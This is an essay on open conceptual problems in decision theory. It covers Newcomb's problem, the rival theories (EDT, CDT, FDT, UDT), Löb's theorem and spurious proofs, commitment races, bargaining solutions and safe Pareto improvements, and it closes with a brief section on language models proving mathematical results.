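# Can language models make progress on open conceptual problems in decision theory?

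## Newcomb's problem and the rival theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. The philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists who work on it share a large body of settled mathematics but have no agreed account of rational choice. Since 1969 they have argued over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which two principles that each look obviously correct lead to opposite choices. The theories that grew out of this argument still differ on what a person facing the puzzle should do.

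Disagreements of this kind are an awkward test for artificial intelligence. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The two combine well in mathematics, because a model can propose a proof and a proof assistant can check whether it is valid. But a proof assistant can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because all parties already accept each other's arithmetic and disagree about which calculation an agent should act on.

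### Expected utility

The rival theories start from a common idea: an agent should weigh each possible outcome of an act by its probability. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Take an act A and a list of possible states of the world, S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which holds. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × u(A and Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ if A) is the probability of the state if the agent performs the act, u gives the utility of the outcome, and Σ stands for adding up the products over all the states. A rational agent performs the act with the highest total.

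The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, a pass is worth 1 to her and a fail −8. If she does not study, she has more fun, so a pass is worth 5 and a fail −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, against 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. Yet not studying is better in both states, passing and failing, since 5 beats 1 and −2 beats −8. Decision theorists say that an act which does better in every state *dominates* its rival. The student might conclude from this that studying is a waste, but she would be wrong, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

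The formula leaves the meaning of "if" open. For the student this hardly matters, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence that she will pass. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads but has no influence on it.

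### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which an agent's choice is like that first toss, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

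| | Opaque box full (forecast: one box) | Opaque box empty (forecast: both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick revisited the rival arguments in Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The expected-utility argument supports taking only the opaque box, because someone who does so will almost certainly leave with a million dollars, while someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000. The dominance argument supports taking both, because together they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whether or not the million is there.

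Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, "with people thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

### Evidence and causes

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, traced the conflict to two readings of the "if". They called the quantity behind one-boxing "value", V. It measures how welcome the news of an act would be:

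V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A and Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is ordinary conditional probability, P(Sᵢ and A) divided by P(A). It is how confident the agent would be in state Sᵢ if she learned that she had performed act A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent maximises V.

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is proportional to money. Then

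V(one box) = 1,000,000p

V(both boxes) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner did this calculation and saw no puzzle.

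Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the other quantity, which Gibbard and Harper called "utility", U. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they were developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis in 1972:

U(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A and Sᵢ)

The expression A > Sᵢ stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". Her choice cannot affect a box that the predictor filled or left empty yesterday. So the probability that the box would be full if she took one is the same as the probability that it would be full if she took both, and each equals her present confidence that it is full. Call that confidence q:

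U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy p does not enter into the comparison, so a causal theorist takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor. Howard Sobel, who defended CDT, and Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, agree that certainty makes no difference. Some people think it must, and Ahmed calls the attraction of that idea a cognitive illusion in an abstract included in PhilPapers' bibliography *Causal decision theory*.

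Nozick defended U over V with a case that has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. A man does not know which of two people is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but if he maximises V he may give up the academic career, because choosing it would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since playing baseball will not change who the son's father is. But he also gave a warning that later writers have not always heeded. An easy case does not settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes one easy and the other difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently.

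The usual version of this objection involves smoking. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both a taste for it and cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes that smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and that she puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Smoking then has a V of −7 and abstaining a V of −2, so EDT recommends that she abstain, even though she knows that smoking would do her no harm. Evidential theorists can reply with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". An agent with the gene can already feel her craving, and once she has taken it into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares, two critics of EDT, point out that this repair has a drawback, since the repaired theory also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

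The textbook also argues for two-boxing without an analogy. Suppose that a trusted friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the friend's advice before any signal arrives, and if she follows EDT, she ignores it.

### Playing against a copy

A predictor this skilled is science fiction, but David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the much more familiar prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On Lewis's account, each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem.

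The prisoner's dilemma most clearly resembles Newcomb's problem when the other player is an exact copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives each player $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. These payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation in place of the full box. An evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her copy cooperates too. A causal theorist defects because she reasons that she cannot influence someone in another room, and she and her copy each get $1,000.

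The correlation need not be perfect either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, they serve five years each. If both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight years. Conditional on her choice, her expected sentence is four years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so EDT favours silence even between people who merely think alike, while CDT still favours confession.

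Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They think both older theories misdescribe what an agent chooses. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but the answers match because both calculators compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Similarly, an agent and her copy carry out the same decision procedure, and an accurate predictor has a model of it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent therefore asks which *output of this procedure* would have the best results, taking into account every place where the procedure runs.

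The contrast with CDT shows in the formulas. Both theories borrow an operator, *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one sets a variable to a value by hand, recalculates whatever lies downstream of that variable in a diagram of dependencies, and leaves everything else alone. The agent picks the act a that maximises

CDT: E[V | do(ACT = a)]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, E its expectation, P the agent's beliefs, G the diagram and x her observations. Under CDT she intervenes on her bodily act, which is not upstream of the predictor's forecast, whereas under FDT she intervenes on the output of her decision function, which is upstream of both the act and the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as evidential decision theory but for a different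 reason. In the smoking gene case, the agent smokes under FDT, as she does under CDT, because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning and the probability of cancer is the same whatever her decision function returns.

FDT also differs from both older theories in cases where the agent learns the prediction before she acts. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the million is there only if the predictor forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose both are full. A causal theorist takes both boxes, and so does an evidential theorist, because her choice is no longer evidence about something she can already see. An agent following FDT leaves the $1,000. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar but less artificial case. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in the city.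 The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential theorist has any reason to pay. Both know this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
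| Smoking gene | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, belongs to the same family and handles such cases explicitly. A UDT agent compares *policies*, complete plans that assign an act to every observation she might make. She judges them from the standpoint she had before observing anything, rather than asking which act is best given what she now sees. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the policy "leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full, otherwise take everything" has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. The policy "always take everything" has an expected value of $11,000. The agent adopts the better policy and follows it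 even when she sees that both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, so the two theories differ little.

Both theories have a weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Logic determines what a decision function returns, so asking what would happen if it returned something else means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a diagram that shows which things depend on the function, and they describe working out how to obtain one as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The older theories have unsolved problems too, but CDT at least has Pearl's worked-out account of how to learn its diagrams from observation and experiment.

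### The argument from riches

The oldest argument against two-boxing is that two-boxers end up with $1,000 while one-boxers end up millionaires. David Lewis named it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) after the one-boxers' taunt: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed making the same argument, that as surely as fire burns, "so too will one-boxing enrich us". Nobody disputes this prediction, and even a causal theorist about to open both boxes expects to find $1,000.

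The two-boxer replies that the million dollars was never available to her. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this does not count in favor of irrationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but it does not follow that buying a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. The one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while the two-boxers took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

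Lewis, a convinced two-boxer, asked whether this reply should move someone who does not already accept CDT, and concluded that it should not. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that from now on she will reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. An agent who believes the announcement expects the million to go with that choice, which gives the choice the higher V and so makes it rational by that standard. The rewarded choice would have to be both rational and irrational according to EDT, so there can be no such predictor. An evidential theorist can therefore never be in the position the causal theorist describes, foreseeing at the time of choice that the irrational act will be richly rewarded and the rational one will not. That description makes sense only on a causal conception of rationality, and Lewis called the result "a standoff".

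Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some imaginable cases reward bad reasoning. A predictor might pay only those who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this would not show that choosing alphabetically is rational. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can qualify by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal theorist who heard of the game in advance would gladly bind herself to one-box before the forecast. In their view, if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had. They also turn the taunt against the evidential theorists who made it, since evidential theorists end up poor in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker case.

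Causal theorists can grant nearly all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and that someone who failed to do so prepared badly. They still hold that once the boxes are filled, taking both is rational and taking one is not. The disagreement then becomes whether a theory of rationality evaluates single acts in given circumstances or the kind of agent who performs them.

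One-boxers compare the winnings of people who choose differently, while two-boxers compare the options of one person, with the contents of the boxes held fixed. The first comparison supports one-boxing only if an agent should take into account the link between her choice and the earlier forecast, as EDT and FDT imply and CDT denies. The second supports two-boxing only if she should disregard that link. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues from the evidential side that a person who has settled on two-boxing can justify it only by the aim of getting more than she would have got by one-boxing, and that this aim is not intelligible. Causal theorists regard that aim as the whole point of choosing. An experiment would not settle the dispute, because both camps would forecast the same winnings if a laboratory ran the game a thousand times.

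### How philosophers divide

After half a century, philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers who completed a survey in 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, a plurality of 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) The other 714, or 40% of all respondents, skipped the question or said that they did not know the issue well enough. Every other main question in the survey received more answers.

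Readers of *Scientific American* had instead favored taking one box. Nozick reported in Gardner's column that, of the first 148 who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions of the problem were impossible or inconsistent, four held that the predictor could not exist, and five recommended cheating.

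## What is open in decision theory, and what would count as progress

Newcomb's problem is the best-known open question in decision theory, but the theories that grew out of it have raised many others. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that the field used to have one major open problem and now has "a whole bunch more". Dai listed seven and knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

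Open problems in decision theory include what would follow from an act that the agent provably will not take, how far an agent should bind herself to a policy chosen in advance, and how agents who reason differently can settle on one of many possible agreements. A proof can answer part of each question, and the rest depends on which definition one adopts.

### What would follow from an act the agent will not take

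To choose between acts, an agent has to consider what would happen if it performed each one, including those it will reject. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how hard this is for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, such as a program that knows its own source code.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should take the $10. But if it knows itself well enough to be certain it will, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The conditional probability that evidential decision theory needs to evaluate taking the $5 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

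The agent could instead look for proofs of sentences such as "if I take the $5, I get $5". But in standard logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent does not take the $5, "if I take the $5, I get a fortune" and "if I take the $5, I get nothing" are both true.

Demski and Garrabrant make the trouble exact with two short programs. The universe U outputs the value of whatever bill the agent A takes. A spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

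(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect A to find no such proof, yet it always takes the $5 if its search is long enough.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem is:

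If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The sentence □P → P expresses only that a proof of P would be trustworthy, so one might expect the system to prove it for every P. By Löb's theorem, the system can do this only for sentences that it proves anyway. The argument needs a self-referential sentence Ψ, equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then P":

1. From a proof of Ψ one can construct a proof of P, because Ψ together with □Ψ yields P, and the system can confirm □Ψ by checking the proof of Ψ. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
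2. By assumption the system proves □P → P. It therefore proves □Ψ → P.
3. The sentence □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ, and it can confirm □Ψ.
4. From □Ψ and □Ψ → P it derives P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions on the knowledge or belief operator □ that are enough to prove Löb's theorem once self-referential sentences are available. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent as a result.

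To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A finds it if it searches for long enough, and since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the $5.
2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P is an if-sentence with a false first part, and it is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing but the source code of A and U, so the formal system can reproduce it and prove □P → P.
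5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

A has not made a logical mistake. The sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because A takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer does not help, since it is the more thorough searcher that finds the proof. (Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a version for searches with a length limit, which holds once the limit is large enough.)

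Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs and find fault with most of them. An agent could try the shortest proofs first and act on whatever it finds. It would take the $10 here, but in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be spurious. An agent could also allow for some uncertainty about its own behaviour. But if it believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it turn right, it will expect turning right to go badly, so it will turn left for no good reason.

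It could instead occasionally try every act at random and learn from the results. This works better, but an act taken at random can have different consequences from the same act taken as a policy. An employer who can read a security guard's source code might overlook a one-off random theft but still refuse to hire a guard who steals as a policy.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another known repair, in which the agent responds to any proof that it will take a particular act by doing something else. If there were a proof that it takes the $5, it would take the $10, so a sound system contains no such proof. The agent therefore can't prove in advance what it will do, which blocks the spurious argument. This leaves open how an agent that does know what it will do should think about the alternatives.

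We can prove that A takes the $5. Whether a proposed rule for "what would happen if" leads a given program to the $10 is also a mathematical question, but which rule to choose is not. Everybody agrees that the agent should take the $10, so the five-and-ten problem can refute a rule, but passing it doesn't show that a rule is correct. The rule must also determine whether an agent's copy would have acted differently if the agent had, and CDT and FDT disagree about that. Demski and Garrabrant even consider the possibility that such questions have no correct answers. A person who writes down a decision problem can compare agents by plugging in one after another, but only because she has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the world can't rely on that separation.

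### How far to bind oneself in advance

A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a stark example of how this can lose her money. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of the game before the toss and will never play it again.

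Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent case without Omega. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob, who then states his honest probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero, while hiding it leaves Bob's probability at one half and costs her 25 cents. But if Bob knows that Alice shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on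 average, compared with 25 cents for never showing a card. An updateless Alice who draws a low card hides it and loses 25 cents, because the policy of hiding low cards would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high one.

The objection to paying Omega is that the agent knows which way the coin fell. Parfit's hitchhiker at least survives because she is someone who pays. The agent in Nesov's case gets nothing from being such a person, and would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way, which she knows it didn't. A causal theorist can say, as she does about the argument from riches, that irrational people sometimes do better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses blackmail as an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer will leave her victim alone if she knows he would expose them both out of spite, but this doesn't make spite rational once she has made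 the threat. One of Nesov's commenters answered the objection by arguing that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y happens.

Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The natural response is that Omega has appeared and No-mega has not, but if the agent may take that into account, it is unclear why she must ignore how the coin landed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises a similar question about where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from.

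Given a list of policies and a set of starting probabilities, finding the best policy is a calculation. But the starting point itself is a matter of definition, and no human ever held a complete set of beliefs before observing anything. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent smaller than its world has to keep thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all the agent's decisions.

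Settling on a policy early can also be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that agents who care only about consequences will therefore want to commit before the others do. On Kokotajlo's account, becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once. "Before" here refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when she commits, not to clock time. All of them would do better to think first, but each has a reason to commit while she still knows little, so two drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same time and crash.

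*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands before they find out. A clause that revokes the demand if the two clash isn't an easy fix, because a rival who knows about the clause can exploit it by demanding more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a solution in April 2025, but its author soon reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument.

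### Which agreement to settle on

Agents who can make binding commitments to each other escape some of these traps. For example, programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists have proved "folk theorems" about such settings. Roughly, any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only her own strategy. The theorems therefore allow a very large number of possible agreements and do not single one out.

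Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the difficulty with a version of Chicken that has these payoffs:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The drivers could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3 to each. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened otherwise. If each is confident that the other would have swerved, each expects 5 and rejects the toss. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, since both have a motive to claim that they were going to dare.

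Bargaining theorists try to single out one agreement by its properties. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the two best-known proposals. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents can divide $100 but get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second can receive at most $50. The Nash solution gives $50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $66.67 to the first and $33.33 to the second, because the first could have gained up to $100 and the second only $50.

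There are reasons for either division. Without the $50 limit, both solutions would split the money equally, and the limit rules out only divisions that neither would have chosen. That is a reason to disregard the limit and use the Nash solution. But the first agent did have more to gain, which is a reason to use Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the first agent has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands total $116.67 and they get nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a scenario in which two AIs end up at war over this difference.

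*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) finds the same problem in asymmetric games, where the players' positions differ and several reasonable standards conflict. In a symmetric game, under every impartial standard, the players should hold a fair lottery between the best outcomes if they can.

Dai also lists interactions between agents with different decision theories as an open problem. Suppose a population is 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, nobody can tell which is which, and they are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use. The UDT agents cooperate, because they know that most of the others will decide as they do, and receive $900,000 on average. The CDT agents defect and average $901,000. The CDT agents can therefore use the "why aren't you rich?" argument, which is usually made against CDT. The UDT agents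 can reply that they would have averaged only $1,000 if they had all defected. Whether the result counts against UDT depends on whether one compares the agents' winnings or the policies available to them.

The Nash solution is provably the only one that satisfies four particular axioms, but no theorem shows that those axioms capture fairness or that an independently designed agent will share them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), by Johannes Treutlein, considers agents who cannot communicate and proposes the Nash solution as a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out. This is an argument about what other reasoners will find salient, and a proof could not replace it.

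### Five kinds of contribution

A person or a machine could make progress on these problems by proving a theorem from fixed axioms, finding a counterexample or a new case, introducing a definition or formalism, changing informed opinion with an argument or distinction, or deciding between rival theories. Researchers recognise each kind of contribution in a different way.

Nash's bargaining theorem is a clear case of the first kind. Its four axioms are that the agents leave no joint gain unclaimed, that the solution treats them symmetrically, that it does not depend on the scale used to measure each agent's utility, and that it does not change when options nobody would have chosen are removed. Anyone can check that only one solution satisfies all four, so someone who prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has to accept the theorem and reject an axiom. A proof can also show that expert intuition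 is wrong. Critch and colleagues used Löb's theorem to solve a game between programs, and they report that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and academics mispredicted its outcome.

What a theorem settles can depend on how its terms are defined. Critch and colleagues left open how two mirror-image programs would play against each other, because the obvious symmetry argument fails if the proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" differently. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, and they checked the result in Lean.

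New cases have driven work in decision theory since Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, noted that the argument that one-boxers end up richer had not proved decisive, and looked for a case in which a causal theorist would voluntarily lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he should buy neither.

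A CDT buyer buys a box. He reasons that the contents are already fixed and that the seller left at most one box empty. His probabilities for the two boxes being full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of at least 0.5 of being full. By his calculation, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If the seller offers him the chance the day before to pay $0.20 to avoid the transaction, he accepts, because he foresees that he would otherwise buy a box. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

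This counts as progress because a causal theorist can verify from his own formula that he would buy. He still has to decide what to conclude from that, and Oesterheld and Conitzer list five replies: that nobody could set up the case, that it is irrelevant to the merits of CDT, that buying is acceptable, that CDT needs a modification which preserves two-boxing, or that CDT is wrong. Their arguments are most effective against the first reply. The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize, and people are predictable enough for that. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. The case leaves defenders of CDT with fewer positions they can hold, but it does not refute the theory.

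The same two researchers introduced a new definition in 2022. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. It avoids the question of which agreement is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in their version of Chicken, to which they add a third option for the second driver: she can concede, in which case she gets 0 and the first driver gets 8. Conceding is always worse for her than swerving, so she would never do it of her own accord. The drivers agree to play a symbolic round of Chicken first, and they bind themselves to real actions and side payments that depend on its result. If the symbolic result is that the first driver dares and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and the first pays her 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements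 for the other results, the payoffs become:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver swerves | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The players' preferences among the outcomes have not changed, so they have no reason to play differently, and nobody does worse. A crash now gives each of them −2 instead of −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove, under various conditions, exactly when such improvements exist. Their theorems assume, as part of the definition, that players never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other players do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

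Nobody can prove a definition correct, so the usual sign of success is that other people find it useful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) adapts the definition of safe Pareto improvements to programs that renegotiate when their demands clash, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has built a research agenda around the definition. This evidence of uptake is weaker than it looks, because Oesterheld co-wrote the 2026 extension and advised on the agenda. Part of the original difficulty also remains, since a game may allow many safe improvements, some better for one player and some for the other, and the players have to choose among them. The 2024 paper only partly solves this problem.

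Gibbard and Harper's separation of V from U is probably the field's most successful distinction. It allowed each side of the debate over Newcomb's problem to state what the other was maximising, though it did not settle which boxes to take. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) attempts something similar for FDT, which it analyses as a combination of updatelessness and an unusual notion of causality on which an agent's decision affects every copy of her decision procedure. Updatelessness makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, so the reason to cooperate there must come from the notion of causality. A philosopher could therefore accept one idea and reject the other.

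A distinction of this kind has succeeded when well-informed people argue differently because of it, which can take years to see. Individual changes of mind are easier to find. By 2023, for example, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was "even on the right track", given the problems it had revealed.

No verdict between the rival theories has gained general acceptance. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as superior to both EDT and CDT, but Dai thinks their institute may have been wrong to promote it as a clear advance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus between EDT and CDT. There is also no agreed test for choosing between the theories, because they differ on which cases matter and what it means to do well in them.

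## What AI has done on open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has an agreed test for solutions, because mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, though they may argue over whether a problem is worth solving. That helps language models, which in 2026 solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous.

### How a model finds a proof

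A model working on an open problem lists possible approaches, tries them, abandons those that fail and eventually writes a proof. A human expert or a proof assistant then accepts or rejects the proof. After a rejection, the model can try again.

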